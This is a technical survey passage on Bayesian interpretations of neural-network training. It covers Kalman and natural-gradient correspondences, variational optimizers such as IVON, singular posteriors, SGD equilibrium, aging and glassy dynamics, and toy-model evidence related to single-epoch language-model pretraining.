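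### The Kalman update for one mean

The Kalman filter covers the case where a Gaussian is exact. In the earlier normal model, each x has mean w and variance 1. Suppose the current posterior has mean m and variance P. Multiplying it by the likelihood of a new x gives the exponent

−(w − m)²/(2P) − (x − w)²/2.

This is quadratic in w, so the new posterior is also normal. Its precision and mean are

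1/P_new = 1/P + 1,

m_new = m + P_new (x − m).

The factor P_new is the Kalman gain, the fraction of the way from m to x that the mean moves. Each example adds 1 to the precision, so if we start from a flat prior, the gain at example n is 1/n. The gradient of the loss (x − m)²/2 with respect to m is m − x, so the mean follows stochastic gradient descent with learning rate 1/n. The rate decreases because each new measurement is averaged with a growing number of equally precise ones. A prior with variance 1 acts like one extra example and makes the gain 1/(n + 1).

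### Ollivier's theorem

A network's output is not linear in its weights, so the posterior is not Gaussian. The extended Kalman filter replaces the network with its linear approximation at the current weights and then applies Kalman's update. Ollivier (2017), in *Online Natural Gradient as a Kalman Filter*, proved that, for a fixed parameter, this filter is identical to a form of online natural gradient descent. Natural gradient descent multiplies each gradient by the inverse of a Fisher information matrix J, here a running average:

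J_n = (1 − η_n) J_(n−1) + η_n × (Fisher matrix for example n),

w_n = w_(n−1) − η_n J_n⁻¹ × (gradient on example n).

If η_n = 1/(n + 1) and J_0 is the inverse of the prior covariance, w_n equals the filter's mean at every step. The filter adds each example's Fisher matrix to its precision matrix, P⁻¹, and moves the weights by P times the gradient. The accumulated precision divided by n + 1 is the average J_n, so the step is J_n⁻¹/(n + 1) times the gradient.

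The theorem applies to any smooth network whose outputs are the mean parameters of an exponential family, such as the probabilities a language model assigns to the next token. The update is close to Bottou and Le Cun's rule described earlier, but uses the Fisher matrix instead of the Hessian.

The extended Kalman filter only approximates the posterior of a nonlinear model, so an algorithm that matches it exactly is still only approximately Bayesian. Ollivier also warns that a rate of 1/(n + 1) is often much too slow when training starts far from the optimum. For a model with 125 million weights, J is prohibitively large, with about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ entries.

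### A constant learning rate as forgetting

Ollivier's second result covers larger learning rates. Suppose we multiply the log likelihood of all earlier examples by 1 − η before each new example. An example seen k steps ago then has weight (1 − η)^k, and over a long run the weights sum to 1/η. This filter matches natural gradient descent with a constant learning rate η. At η = 0.001, its effective memory is about 1,000 examples, however long training continues.

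This gives another candidate for the sample size n. In the normal model the Fisher matrix is 1, so the natural and ordinary gradients are the same. With η = 0.01, the total weight is 100 and the filter's standard deviation is 0.1. But the estimate's standard deviation around the true mean is only 0.07, as found earlier, which is what a plain average of 199 examples would have. So even in this model, n could be 1/η or about 2/η.

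The memory length of ordinary gradient descent varies with the curvature of the loss. In a direction with curvature κ, each step with learning rate η closes a fraction ηκ of the distance to the minimum, so the memory is about 1/(ηκ) steps. With η = 0.01, that is 100 steps for a curvature of 1 and 10,000 for a curvature of 0.01.

Learning-rate decay also complicates Ollivier's correspondence, under which the total weight is always 1/η and a new example can add at most 1. Cutting η from 0.001 to 0.0001 raises the total from 1,000 to 10,000, which takes at least 9,000 new examples. A faster cut corresponds to a filter that increases the weight of old examples, as if it had processed them again.

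Forgetting also erases the prior. At η = 0.01, the prior's weight falls to 0.00004 after 1,000 examples. Ollivier shows how to keep the prior's influence constant by regularizing the Fisher matrix and adding a pull towards the prior mean. This pull is weight decay when the prior is centred at zero.

### Adam from moving targets

Forgetting treats old evidence as less reliable but doesn't explain why. Six years before his argument about single-epoch training, Aitchison (2018), in *Bayesian filtering unifies adaptive and non-adaptive neural network optimization methods*, proposed a reason. The derivation runs as follows:

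1. Track each weight separately, because a covariance matrix for all of them is too large.
2. The best value for one weight depends on the current values of the others. As they train, this target moves.
3. Model the target as a random walk with a slight pull towards zero. Each step adds a normal change with standard deviation q.
4. Treat the gradient g as a noisy measurement of the distance to the target, and apply the Kalman update.

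The filter moves the weight downhill by v times g, where v is its variance for that weight. The target's movement adds q² to v at each step, and each measurement removes about v²g². These balance when

v = q / √(average of g²),

which is the step size of the Adam optimizer with learning rate q. If the gradients are small enough, v instead levels off at the variance of the prior, and the update becomes ordinary stochastic gradient descent. The pull towards zero becomes the weight decay used in AdamW.

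The square root depends on how the target moves. Ollivier's forgetting adds an amount proportional to v instead of a constant q², so v settles at a value proportional to 1/(average of g²), with no square root. The derivation therefore explains Adam only if the targets drift at a constant rate that doesn't depend on how precisely the filter has located them. Aitchison chose the random walk because the real movement of the other weights is too complex to model.

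With his settings, the random walk implies a pull towards zero of about 0.0005 per step, but he made the pull a free parameter and used 0.00005.

He tested the resulting optimizer, AdaBayes, on image classifiers trained for at least 200 epochs. These are the best test results for a 34-layer network on two sets of small photographs:

| Optimizer | CIFAR-10 error | CIFAR-10 loss | CIFAR-100 error | CIFAR-100 loss |
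|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic gradient descent | 5.17% | 0.174 | 22.71% | 0.833 |
| Adam | 7.11% | 0.239 | 27.59% | 1.049 |
| AdamW | 5.08% | 0.239 | 24.85% | 1.142 |
| AdaBayes | 4.84% | 0.229 | 22.92% | 0.969 |

AdaBayes beat Adam and AdamW on every measure, but stochastic gradient descent had the lowest log loss on both data sets. Free energy is a sum of log losses, so the Bayesian derivation did not bring the advantage one might expect.

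Like ordinary gradient descent, this filter has more than one memory length. Each step closes a fraction q√(average of g²) of the gap between a weight and its target. With q = 0.001, the memory is 1,000 steps for a weight with a typical gradient of 1, and 10,000 steps for one with a typical gradient of 0.1.

### The Bayesian learning rule

Khan and Rue (2021), in *The Bayesian Learning Rule*, derive many optimizers from one objective. They choose a family of distributions q(w), such as Gaussians, and minimize

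(average of n L_n(w) under q) + (KL divergence from q to the prior).

The posterior minimizes this objective over all distributions, and the minimum is the free energy F_n. If q is restricted to a smaller family, the minimum exceeds F_n by the KL divergence from the best q in that family to the posterior. Methods that minimize such an objective are called variational.

The learning rule is natural gradient descent on the parameters of q. Choosing a Gaussian with a full covariance matrix for q leads to Newton's method. A learning rate of 1 gives exact Bayesian updating in models where the posterior stays in the chosen family. To get stochastic gradient descent, Khan and Rue fix the covariance and replace the average gradient under q with the gradient at its mean, which leaves no estimate of uncertainty. Adam requires several more approximations, including replacing curvatures with squared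 gradients and adding a square root.

*SVRG and Beyond via Posterior Correction* (Daheim, Möllenhoff and colleagues, 2025) writes the rule in a form close to Bayes' theorem. With learning rate η, each update raises the old q to the power 1 − η and multiplies it by new evidence raised to the power η. This is the same forgetting as before, except that if a single example stands in for a data set of N, it enters with weight ηN instead of 1, so the total weight is N instead of 1/η.

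In the normal model with a learning rate of η = 0.01 and N set to a million, the stated standard deviation, which is calculated from N, is 0.001, but the estimate still fluctuates by 0.07 because its actual error depends on the learning rate.

This matters in practice because N is often tuned. *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning* (2025), which adapts pretrained language models by training small added matrices, sets the "effective training data size" to 500,000 or a million, although each run processes only 40,000 examples (5,000 steps with batches of 8).

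### Variational training of language models

Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, trained language models from scratch with a variational optimizer called IVON. It stores a mean and a variance for every weight. Each step works as follows:

1. Draw a set of weights from the Gaussian and compute the minibatch gradient there.
2. For each weight, multiply the gradient by the weight's displacement from its mean and divide by its variance. This gives a noisy estimate of the curvature, which IVON averages over time.
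3. Move the mean by the smoothed gradient, plus weight decay, divided by the averaged curvature plus a constant.
4. Set the variance to 1/N divided by the same denominator, where N is normally the size of the data set.

Three models with the GPT-2 architecture were trained on 49.2 billion tokens of web text. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss per token, so lower is better.

| Parameters | AdamW perplexity | IVON perplexity | Reduction in loss (nats per token) |
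|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 18.1 | 17.9 | 0.01 |
| 355 million | 14.5 | 14.1 | 0.03 |
| 773 million | 13.0 | 12.6 | 0.03 |

IVON used nearly the same amount of compute as AdamW. The comparison has two weaknesses as evidence about single-epoch training. Shen and colleagues took AdamW's settings from earlier work but tuned IVON's by searching on a smaller model, which may explain part of the gain. Their corpus, OpenWebText, also has only about 9 billion tokens, so the models saw the text roughly five times.

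An earlier version of IVON also won both tracks of a 2021 competition that compared entries' predictions with those of a reference posterior computed on hundreds of specialized processors. The winning entry combined several Gaussians from separate training runs. This result shows that a variational optimizer can approximate a posterior's predictions, but not that AdamW does. In a later experiment with a 125-million-parameter GPT-2, Daheim and colleagues added a correction that reduces gradient noise. The correction improved training, but not when measured by running time.

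Methods closer to true filtering, which update once per example, have mostly been applied to smaller problems. In *Bayesian Online Natural Gradient (BONG)*, Jones, Chang and Murphy (2024) take a single natural gradient step on each example's expected log likelihood. They drop the KL term because starting from the previous posterior already keeps the new one close to it. The method is exact in simple models, and one version reproduces the extended Kalman filter. They tested it on the first 2,000 images of a digit data set, with a network of 57,722 weights. A covariance that captured ten directions of correlation performed better than one that treated the weights as independent.

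*Online Learning of Modular Bayesian Deep Receivers* (2025) updates neural networks in radio receivers after each known test signal. *Online Learning via Learned Latent Bayesian Tracking* (2026) criticizes the restrictive covariances of earlier filters and instead applies Kalman updates to a small set of learned variables that control the weights. *From Gradients to Riccati Geometry* (2026) proposes replacing gradient descent with filtering in single-pass training.

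### A Gaussian where two lines cross

All these methods rely on a Gaussian or a small mixture of Gaussians. Wei and Lau (2023), in *Variational Bayesian Neural Networks via Resolution of Singularities*, call the posterior of a singular model "decidedly not Gaussian". In their example with two weights, *a* and *b*, and the function *a* tanh(*bx*), the posterior was still far from Gaussian after 5,000 samples, even when the true parameter was not at a singularity.

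The simpler network f(x) = abx shows what goes wrong. As before, the true function is zero and the noise has unit variance, so the excess loss is a²b²/2. With a standard normal prior, the posterior concentrates around the lines a = 0 and b = 0. The table compares this posterior with three Gaussians after 10,000 examples, ignoring sampling noise. The last column is the average excess loss under each distribution, multiplied by 10,000.

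| Distribution over (a, b) | Standard deviation of each weight | Total excess loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Gaussian with the same mean and covariance | 0.43 | 174 |
| Gaussian that minimizes the variational objective | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Extended Kalman filter started at the origin | 1 | 5,000 |

A Gaussian as wide as the posterior covers the areas between the lines, where the loss is high. The variational Gaussian avoids this by covering only the crossing. It puts 91% of its probability where both weights are within 0.2 of zero, compared with 37% for the posterior. Its free energy is only about 1 nat too high, so an approximation can have a good variational score even when its width is badly wrong.

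The filter fails for a different reason. The Fisher information matrix is zero at the origin, so no example adds precision and the Gaussian stays equal to the prior.

Starting elsewhere doesn't fix the problem. A filter that starts with mean (1, 1) and a variance of 1 for each weight, and is trained on inputs of 1 with noiseless targets of 0, approaches the origin along the diagonal a = b. After 10,000 examples, its standard deviation is 0.07 along that diagonal but still 1 along a = −b. The data rule out weights one standard deviation away along a = −b, where the total excess loss is about 1,200 nats.

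A filter that starts at (2, 1) has the opposite fault. It settles on the line b = 0, with a close to 2. The likelihood is constant along this line, so the posterior density there is proportional to the prior and has precision 1. The filter's Gaussian has precision 2.2 along this line because the filter linearized the network at earlier points where b was not zero.

Robotics researchers call this fault spurious information. It occurs when a robot builds a map while estimating its own position, without an outside reference for its orientation. *Affine EKF* (2024) explains that the standard filter becomes overconfident about orientation, and cites simulations in which more accurate linearization did not fix this. *An EKF-SLAM algorithm with consistency properties* (2015) removes the overconfidence by using coordinates that respect the symmetry, and *Exploiting Symmetries to Design EKFs with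 Consistency Properties for Navigation and SLAM* (2019) proves a general result of this kind. A network's rescaling symmetries could allow a similar fix, but much of its degeneracy depends on the data and is unknown in advance.

The difference between the last two Gaussians in the table may explain two results that seem to conflict. Jones and colleagues found that averaging predictions over weights drawn directly from their Gaussians was generally much worse than using the mean weights. Shen and colleagues found that such averaging helped when they used more than eight samples. IVON computes its gradients at sampled weights, so it can shrink the Gaussian where those samples have high loss, whereas the linearized filters evaluate the network only at the mean weights.

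A good variational fit does not guarantee good predictions. For the exact posterior, the same coefficient λ appears in both the free energy, as λ log n, and the excess loss, as λ/n. Wei and Lau point out that a variational approximation generally has a different coefficient for each, so lowering the free energy need not lower the excess loss.

A single Gaussian also cannot reproduce the Bayesian phase transitions described earlier. The shift from minimum A to minimum B at 1,457 samples requires the learner to keep some probability near B while it still favours A. A narrow Gaussian around A puts almost no probability near B, and later examples cannot restore the lost probability. A mixture could cover both minima, but only if it already has a component near B.

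### Whether the correspondence explains ordinary training

So far the correspondence has been more useful for designing optimizers than for explaining why existing ones work. Khan and Rue say they do not claim that successful algorithms work well because they can be derived from the learning rule. The rule is flexible, and the approximations can be chosen to yield a given optimizer, so such a derivation is weak evidence that the optimizer tracks a posterior.

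Adam also has a different Bayesian interpretation. *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce* (2025) shows that Adam's running averages can be interpreted as estimates of the gradient's mean and variance, obtained by online variational inference. This infers the current gradient rather than the best weights, so it doesn't provide a posterior over solutions.

A stronger test is whether an optimizer's internal statistics predict something that a posterior should predict. Shen and colleagues used the variances from training to estimate how the loss on each training image would change if that image had been left out. For an ImageNet classifier trained with IVON, this estimate closely followed the loss on unseen images. The same calculation with AdamW's squared gradients fell towards zero, as the training loss did. In this respect, IVON's variances, unlike AdamW's statistics, behaved like uncertainty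 about the weights. Single-epoch training would need a different test, because the loss on each new batch already measures performance on unseen data.

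## Whether training equilibrates: mixing times, aging and glassy dynamics

Training can resemble Bayesian learning even if the optimizer's internal statistics don't track a posterior. If the posterior were the equilibrium distribution of training, and training ran long enough to reach it, the final weights would be a random draw from the posterior. Both conditions are doubtful in pretraining.

### What the equilibrium would be

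Langevin dynamics is the simplest case. It follows the gradient and adds independent Gaussian noise of the same size in every direction:

w ← w − η∇L(w) + √(2ηT) z.

Here η is the learning rate, T the temperature and z a vector of standard normal numbers. For small η, the equilibrium is the Gibbs distribution, with density proportional to exp(−L(w)/T). This is the posterior if L is the empirical loss, the prior is flat and T = 1/n.

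Ordinary training gets its noise from minibatches. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, derived the equilibrium of stochastic gradient descent (SGD) near a minimum. They assume that the learning rate is constant and small, the loss is quadratic with positive curvature in every direction, and the gradient noise is Gaussian with a constant covariance. The weights then settle into a Gaussian distribution around the minimum. In the simple case where the noise and the curvature share the same axes, the variance in a direction with curvature κ is

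ηc/(2Bκ),

where B is the batch size and c is the variance of a single example's gradient in that direction. The posterior's variance is 1/(nκ). The two agree in every direction only if c is the same in every direction and η = 2B/(nc). When c varies, the best single learning rate uses its average. Multiplying the gradients by the inverse of the noise covariance instead would give the exact posterior.

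In the earlier model of a normal mean, with a million examples and batches of one, this learning rate is only 0.000002. If w starts at a distance of 1 from the minimum, the expected distance after one pass is 0.14, or about 140 posterior standard deviations. It falls to one standard deviation after about 3.5 passes. If there are many weights and the noise covariance equals the Hessian, closing 63% of the distance to the minimum along a direction with a hundredth of the average curvature takes 50 passes. Mandt and colleagues also argue that no sampler based on stochastic gradients can produce more than one useful posterior sample per pass. They add that their assumptions often fail early in training, while the weights are still approaching a minimum.

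The equilibrium also depends on the optimizer. *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training* calculates it for a quadratic valley, where quadrupling the batch size cuts the excess loss to a quarter for SGD, but only to half for an optimizer that uses just the signs of the gradients.

In *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*, Chaudhari and Soatto (2017) drop the assumption of a quadratic loss. They write the equilibrium density as exp(−Φ/T) and prove that the potential Φ equals the loss only if the noise is isotropic, meaning equally strong in every direction. In small image classifiers, the noise was far from isotropic, with a covariance matrix whose rank was between 0.3% and 2% of the number of weights.

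Uneven noise can also make the weights circulate. Suppose the loss has curvature 1 along the first axis and 10 along the second, and the noise pushes the weights only along the diagonal, towards (1, 1) or (−1, −1). The weights return quickly along the second axis and slowly along the first, so both return paths curve clockwise. The distribution of the weights can stay constant while they keep circling. Physicists call this a non-equilibrium steady state, although it counts as an equilibrium in the broader sense used so far.

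Chaudhari and Soatto looked for such loops by training a small network on 7-by-7-pixel digits for 100,000 epochs and discarding the first 1,000. The weights' movements had slow periodic components and stayed correlated over long intervals, unlike pure random motion. The theory assumes that a unique equilibrium exists, and they acknowledge that practical networks train for only a few epochs.

### Testing for a temperature

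*Phase diagram and eigenvalue dynamics of stochastic gradient descent* (2025) treats the ratio of learning rate to batch size as a temperature, assuming that a stationary solution exists. The fluctuation-dissipation theorem, which relates a system's spontaneous fluctuations to its response to a small push, provides a test of this idea. Under Langevin dynamics in a quadratic bowl, the variance in a direction with curvature κ is T/κ, and a constant force f moves the average by f/κ. The variance divided by the response per unit of force is therefore T in every direction. For SGD, the same ratio is ηc/(2B), where η is the learning rate, B is the batch size and c is the noise variance in that direction, so two directions whose noise variances differ a hundredfold have temperatures that differ a hundredfold.

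Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, applied a test of this kind to six ordinary SGD settings that might act as a temperature, and all six failed. Dong got a true temperature only by adding Gaussian noise to the weights. However, *Broken Ergodicity and the Violation of the Fluctuation-Dissipation Theorem Lead to Generalization* (2026) reports that SGD in unregularized linear regression changes from equilibrium to non-equilibrium behaviour when the model becomes complex enough to fit its training data exactly.

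### The time to cross a barrier

Even with ideal Langevin noise, equilibrium can take too long. Consider the loss

L(w) = 0.1 (w² − 1)²,

which has two equally good minima at −1 and 1, separated by a barrier of height 0.1 at w = 0. In equilibrium, half the probability lies on each side. A run that starts at −1 has to cross the barrier to reach the other side. When the barrier is much higher than T, a formula that Hendrik Kramers derived in 1940 gives the average crossing time as

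2π/√(κ_min κ_top) × exp(barrier height/T),

where κ_min is the curvature at the minimum and κ_top the size of the curvature at the top of the barrier. Here these are 0.8 and 0.4, so the factor in front is 11.1. Time is again the sum of the learning rates, so a run of 400,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.001 lasts 400 units.

| Temperature | Average crossing time | Chance of crossing in 400 units |
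|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1,650 | 22% |
| 0.01 | 245,000 | 0.16% |
| 0.005 | 5.4 billion | 1 in 13 million |

Halving the temperature from 0.01 to 0.005 multiplies the crossing time by 22,000. Within one well, the average distance to the minimum shrinks by a factor of e every 1.25 time units, or 1,250 steps, at any temperature. At T = 0.01, many runs started at −1 would soon reach the equilibrium distribution within the left well, but almost none would reach the right well before the runs end. The mixing time of the whole process is therefore the crossing time.

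More data makes the posterior harder to sample, because its temperature is 1/n for n training examples. With 10,000 examples, a barrier of 0.1 in the average loss is 1,000 times the temperature, so the time to cross it contains a factor of exp(1,000).

A sampler that starts from a checkpoint avoids the problem because the localizing Gaussian removes the second well. With the settings used earlier for the two-layer language model, the Gaussian adds a curvature of 100, while the barrier's curvature is no lower than −8.7, so the combined function has a single well around the checkpoint. The chain settles there in about 20 steps and almost never visits the other minimum, where the Gaussian penalty is 200. The chain can reach equilibrium in this localized posterior even if the training run that produced the checkpoint is far from equilibrium.

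Mixing can be slow even inside a single basin, where there are no barriers to cross. A direction with curvature κ takes about 1/κ time units to relax, so directions with curvature below 0.0025 do not settle within 400 units. Dong's thermal account of how abilities form assumes that the weights mix within a basin before they leave it, but Dong notes that nobody has proved this for transformers trained with SGD.

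Dong tested how the waiting time depends on the number of parts an ability needs, using small transformers that saw each example once. Each additional missing part multiplied the wait by roughly 6 in one task and by at least 11 in another. One would expect this exponential growth if each part added to the height of a barrier. But these tasks give no reward for having only some of the parts, and Dong points out that learning theory predicts exponential growth for such tasks without assuming anything about mixing. The waiting times are therefore not evidence that the network was in equilibrium during the wait.

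### Aging

Physicists can often tell that a system is out of equilibrium without knowing what its equilibrium would be. They let it run for a waiting time t_w, then measure how far it moves during a further time t. For a network, the usual measure is the mean squared displacement, the squared change in each weight between t_w and t_w + t, averaged over all weights. In equilibrium, this displacement depends only on t. In an aging system, the time needed to move a given distance grows with t_w.

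Aging can occur without barriers. Under gradient flow on the earlier loss w⁴/4, starting from w = 1, the weight takes 1.5 units of time to halve at the start, but 301.5 units to halve again after 100 units have passed. On the loss w²/2, halving always takes 0.69 units.

Baity-Jesi and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing Dynamics*, measured displacement in four image classifiers, which had between about 60,000 and 300 million weights. The deepest was an 18-layer ResNet. The learning rate was constant. This matters because a falling rate would slow the weights down whether or not the system aged. Training had three stages:

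1. The loss barely changed, and the displacement did not depend on t_w.
2. The loss fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, and the networks aged.
3. The training loss approached zero and aging stopped. After a correction for the changing strength of the gradient noise, the displacement curves for different t_w coincided. The ResNet run was too short to show this stage clearly.

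Baity-Jesi and colleagues compared these results with the p-spin model, a standard theoretical model of a glass. Glasses form when a liquid cools too fast to reach equilibrium, and they keep relaxing ever more slowly. The p-spin model also ages, but it does so while stuck well above its lowest energy. The networks reached the bottom of the loss without any sign of crossing large barriers, so the researchers attribute the networks' slowdown to a growing number of flat directions.

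The third stage is not a full equilibrium either. The pattern of movement had become steady, but the weights were still diffusing along the bottom of the landscape, with a mean squared displacement that grew in proportion to t.

A much smaller network, with only 10 hidden neurons, behaved more like a glass. It could not fit its training images, and its loss levelled off above zero. The displacement curves for different t_w coincided at short times and separated later, as they do in the p-spin model. Baity-Jesi and colleagues suggest the weights were trapped in poor local minima. *Glassy dynamics near the interpolation transition in deep recurrent networks* (2024) points out that this was their only under-parameterized network, and repeats the measurement on recurrent networks just below, near and above the size needed to fit the data.

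If language models follow the same stages, a single-epoch run ends in the second stage. The model's loss cannot approach zero because text is partly unpredictable, and the model never fits a fixed training set exactly. In that respect it is more like the 10-neuron network than the large classifiers, although its loss is still falling when training stops. The constant-learning-rate phase of a warmup-stable-decay schedule would be a good place to test this.

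### Later comparisons with glasses

In *Glassy dynamics in deep neural networks*, Kerr Winter and Janssen (2024) made a more detailed comparison with glasses formed by interacting particles. They trained about 10,000 small networks, with 4,830 to 34,522 weights in the main experiments. After an initial period of SGD, they switched to Langevin dynamics because minibatch noise is correlated over time and varies in strength.

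The networks behaved only partly like glasses. In a typical glass, each particle first rattles inside a cage formed by its neighbours and escapes much later, and the relaxation time can grow without limit as the temperature falls. The networks showed no caging, and their relaxation times did not diverge at any temperature above zero. But they did age at low temperatures. The share of weights still close to their earlier values also fell as a power of time, with an exponent of about −0.5, as one theory of glasses predicts.

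Other work suggests that parts of a network can settle while the rest keeps changing. *Liquid and solid layers in a thermal deep learning machine* (2025) finds aging in a physics-style model of a deep network, with a loss that falls with the logarithm of time. Some layers keep rearranging, like a liquid, while others are nearly frozen. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* (2026) separates training into a fast part that becomes stationary and a slow part that ages. The fast variables settle as if the slow ones were frozen, much as weights in a river-valley loss landscape settle across the valley while drifting along it.

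*Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) studies grokking, in which a network memorizes its training data and generalizes only much later. It compares copies of a network that branch off from the same run. Copies that branched at the start soon became less alike, but those that branched after 100 or 1,000 steps stayed almost identical for a long time. This experiment does not cover single-epoch training, because grokking depends on memorizing a fixed data set.

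Dong's experiments with language models are closer to pretraining. Dong continued training models of 70 to 410 million parameters on plain text, then added repeated passages that teach a model to copy earlier text. The longer a model had trained on plain text, the longer it took to learn to copy, and beyond a certain point it never learned. Yet the validation loss fell smoothly throughout. If the distribution of the weights had stopped changing during the plain-text phase, the length of that phase would not have affected the delay. Resetting only the attention weights that determine which tokens a model attends to restored learning in all six trials. The history dependence was therefore concentrated in those weights, which suggests that they had become specialized for other uses, not that the whole network had slowed down.

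### Agreement between functions

Different weights can compute the same function, so the distribution of functions might match the posterior even if the distribution of weights does not. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2021), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested this by training between 10,000 and a million networks for each comparison. In the main experiment, networks with two hidden layers learned to separate even from odd handwritten digits using 10,000 training images. They stopped training each network once it completed an epoch with no training errors. They defined a network's function as its answers on 100 test images, so there were 2¹⁰⁰ possible functions.

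They then estimated how often a network with random weights would compute each function, given that it made no training errors. They used a Gaussian process, which describes such networks accurately when the layers are very wide. The two sets of probabilities usually agreed to within a factor of ten, although the possible functions differ in probability by many orders of magnitude. The 913 functions that appeared in both samples accounted for 97.70% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the posterior samples. Agreement was also good for other optimizers and for a network that classified film reviews, and it improved with more training data.

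This is strong evidence that the architecture and the initial distribution of weights largely determine which function SGD finds. We can infer little about mixing from it, because each run started from new random weights and stopped soon after fitting the data. The match could arise even if no run ever moved between basins. The test is also less demanding than the number of possible functions, 2¹⁰⁰, suggests. Errors on different images were nearly independent, so the result mostly means that SGD and the posterior tend to misclassify the same images.

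The experiment does not cover a run that stops early on fresh data. The posterior that Mingard and colleagues used gives zero probability to any function that makes a training error. In text, the same words can have different continuations, so no model could predict every next token correctly, and this posterior would be undefined. A comparable test for language models would need to use a posterior based on log loss and compare networks before they had fitted their data.

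### A tempered posterior as a local steady state

Hennick and De Baerdemacker make a claim about the distribution of weights by modelling late training as diffusion through a porous material. They combine the LLC, λ, with the spectral dimension, d_s, which describes how much of the nearby low-loss space SGD reaches over time. In their model, the distance the weights travel grows as t^(d_s/(2λ)).

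If λ is constant across a region and a steady state exists there, the steady-state density is proportional to exp(−L/D), with the friction constant set to 1. The effective temperature D equals ξ^(2 − 2λ/d_s), where ξ is the length scale at which one describes the motion. The posterior for m samples has the factor exp(−mL) instead, so the steady state is a tempered version of the posterior.

Hennick and De Baerdemacker tested this on many small networks trained to separate two crescents of points. SGD favoured some clusters of solutions more than the posterior did. After the correction for tempering, the KL divergence between the two distributions was only 0.009. But they chose ξ by how well the theory fitted the SGD results, so the close agreement partly results from this fitting.

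They also measured how far the weights of small language models moved when training continued on the original data after convergence. For TinyStories-1M, the distance grew as t^0.33, so it roughly doubled with every eightfold increase in steps. In equilibrium within a bounded region, the distance would level off. The measurement therefore supports slow diffusion but suggests that even this converged model had not reached a steady state. The exponent is not an independent prediction, because they calculate d_s from the measured distances.

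The theory covers long runs near critical points, with large batches and low learning rates, but not a run that stops early on fresh data. Hennick and De Baerdemacker leave for future work whether SGD reaches equilibrium and how long it would take.

### Motion along a set of minima

Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, studies how Langevin noise moves the weights along the minima of a singular model when the learning rate is very small. The weights start at a point of zero loss and stay close to the set of zero-loss points. Larsson divides this set by LLC and multiplicity and derives a candidate for the limiting motion on each part.

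The earlier loss w₁²w₂⁴ shows the result. Its λ is 1/2 on the line w₁ = 0, except at the origin, and 1/4 on the line w₂ = 0. Suppose the weights start on the first line. The motion then works as follows:

1. Noise pushes w₁ slightly away from zero. Because w₁ moves much faster than w₂, it reaches equilibrium while w₂ has barely changed.
2. The average loss, divided by the learning rate η, is then 1/2, the same as λ.
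3. This loss has a slope in w₂, which pulls w₂ towards zero with a strength of 2/|w₂|.
4. Once the weights reach the origin, they move onto the line w₂ = 0 and stay there, wandering along it.

The weights thus drift slowly towards the more degenerate minima, which the posterior also favours. If they start at w₂ = 1 and the gradient noise has variance 2 in each direction, the first three steps of this drift take about 1/(2η²) optimizer steps on average, or 500,000 when η is 0.001. Descending the loss takes only on the order of 1/η optimizer steps. Larsson has not proved that the actual process converges to this limit, or that the motions on different parts join into a single process. The theory assumes a fixed data set and a start at zero loss, so it does not cover a run that stops early on fresh data. Larsson leaves open whether a similar account could describe motion near minima.

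Minibatch noise can change the outcome of training. *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* (Corlouer, 2024) simulates models f(x) = Q(w)x, where Q is a polynomial in one or two weights and the true function is zero. The size of the gradient noise is proportional to the slope of Q, so it disappears wherever Q is flat.

| Loss, up to a constant | Result |
|---|---|
| (w + 1.8)²(w − 1.8)⁴ | Almost all runs left the quadratic minimum for the quartic one |
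| (w + w₀)⁴(w − w₀)⁶ | No run left the less degenerate minimum |
| (w₁² + w₂²)²w₁² | Runs moved slowly along the line w₁ = 0 towards the origin |
| (w₁² + w₂²)²w₁⁴ | Runs stopped on the line w₁ = 0 |

The posterior eventually favours the most degenerate minimum in all four cases, so SGD at least roughly matched it in the first and third. In the last case, both the slope and the noise are zero at every point on the line, so a run can settle anywhere on it, whereas Langevin noise would keep the weights moving. SGD therefore has no unique equilibrium there of the kind Chaudhari and Soatto assume.

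The escapes in the first case probably did not follow Kramers's formula. The curvature at the quadratic minimum is about 168 and the learning rate was 0.01, so their product was about 1.7. When this product is above 2, gradient descent overshoots by more at every step, and random variation between batches would often push it above 2. This would explain why Corlouer found that runs escaped more easily from sharper minima, even though the barrier was higher.

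The first experiment is the closest of these tests to a short run on fresh data. Each run took 500 steps with batches of 20, drawing as many examples as one pass over its 10,000 samples. But the model had only one weight. Corlouer also cautions that large language models typically do not train to convergence and that their critical points tend to be saddles rather than minima.

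## Whether findings from toy models carry over to single-epoch language models

Many experiments that link the LLC to what networks learn use small models, and some train on the same examples for many epochs. These limitations are separate, because a toy task can supply unlimited fresh data and a language model can train on repeated text. The table sorts the main experiments by model size and by whether they repeat training data.

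| Task | Repeated data | Fresh data |
|---|---|---|
| Toy task or small images | Toy model of superposition; modular addition; ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 | Transformers that learn linear regression |
| Language | TinyStories-1M, trained past convergence | Two-layer language model; Pythia models |

Each of the open Pythia language models was trained on about 300 billion tokens, roughly one pass over a text collection called the Pile. The TinyStories experiment by Hennick and De Baerdemacker measured how far the weights moved after convergence, not how the LLC estimate changed during learning. The evidence on repeated data therefore comes almost entirely from toy tasks and images, and the evidence on language comes from models trained on fresh data. A difference between the two groups could be due to the task or to the repetition. The regression transformers help separate these causes because they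 learn a toy task from fresh data.

### Image classifiers and grokking

Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with different learning rates, batch sizes and amounts of momentum. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum were each associated with a lower LLC estimate and higher test accuracy. The training loss fell to about zero in most runs, so it could not have revealed these differences.

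A conventional measure of sharpness might have revealed some of them, because gradient descent with a higher learning rate cannot settle at the sharpest minima.

The comparison also has no direct equivalent in single-epoch training, where different settings usually lead to different losses. In the Pythia models, the LLC estimate mostly rises during training. A learning rate that speeds up learning could therefore raise the estimate at a given step instead of lowering it.

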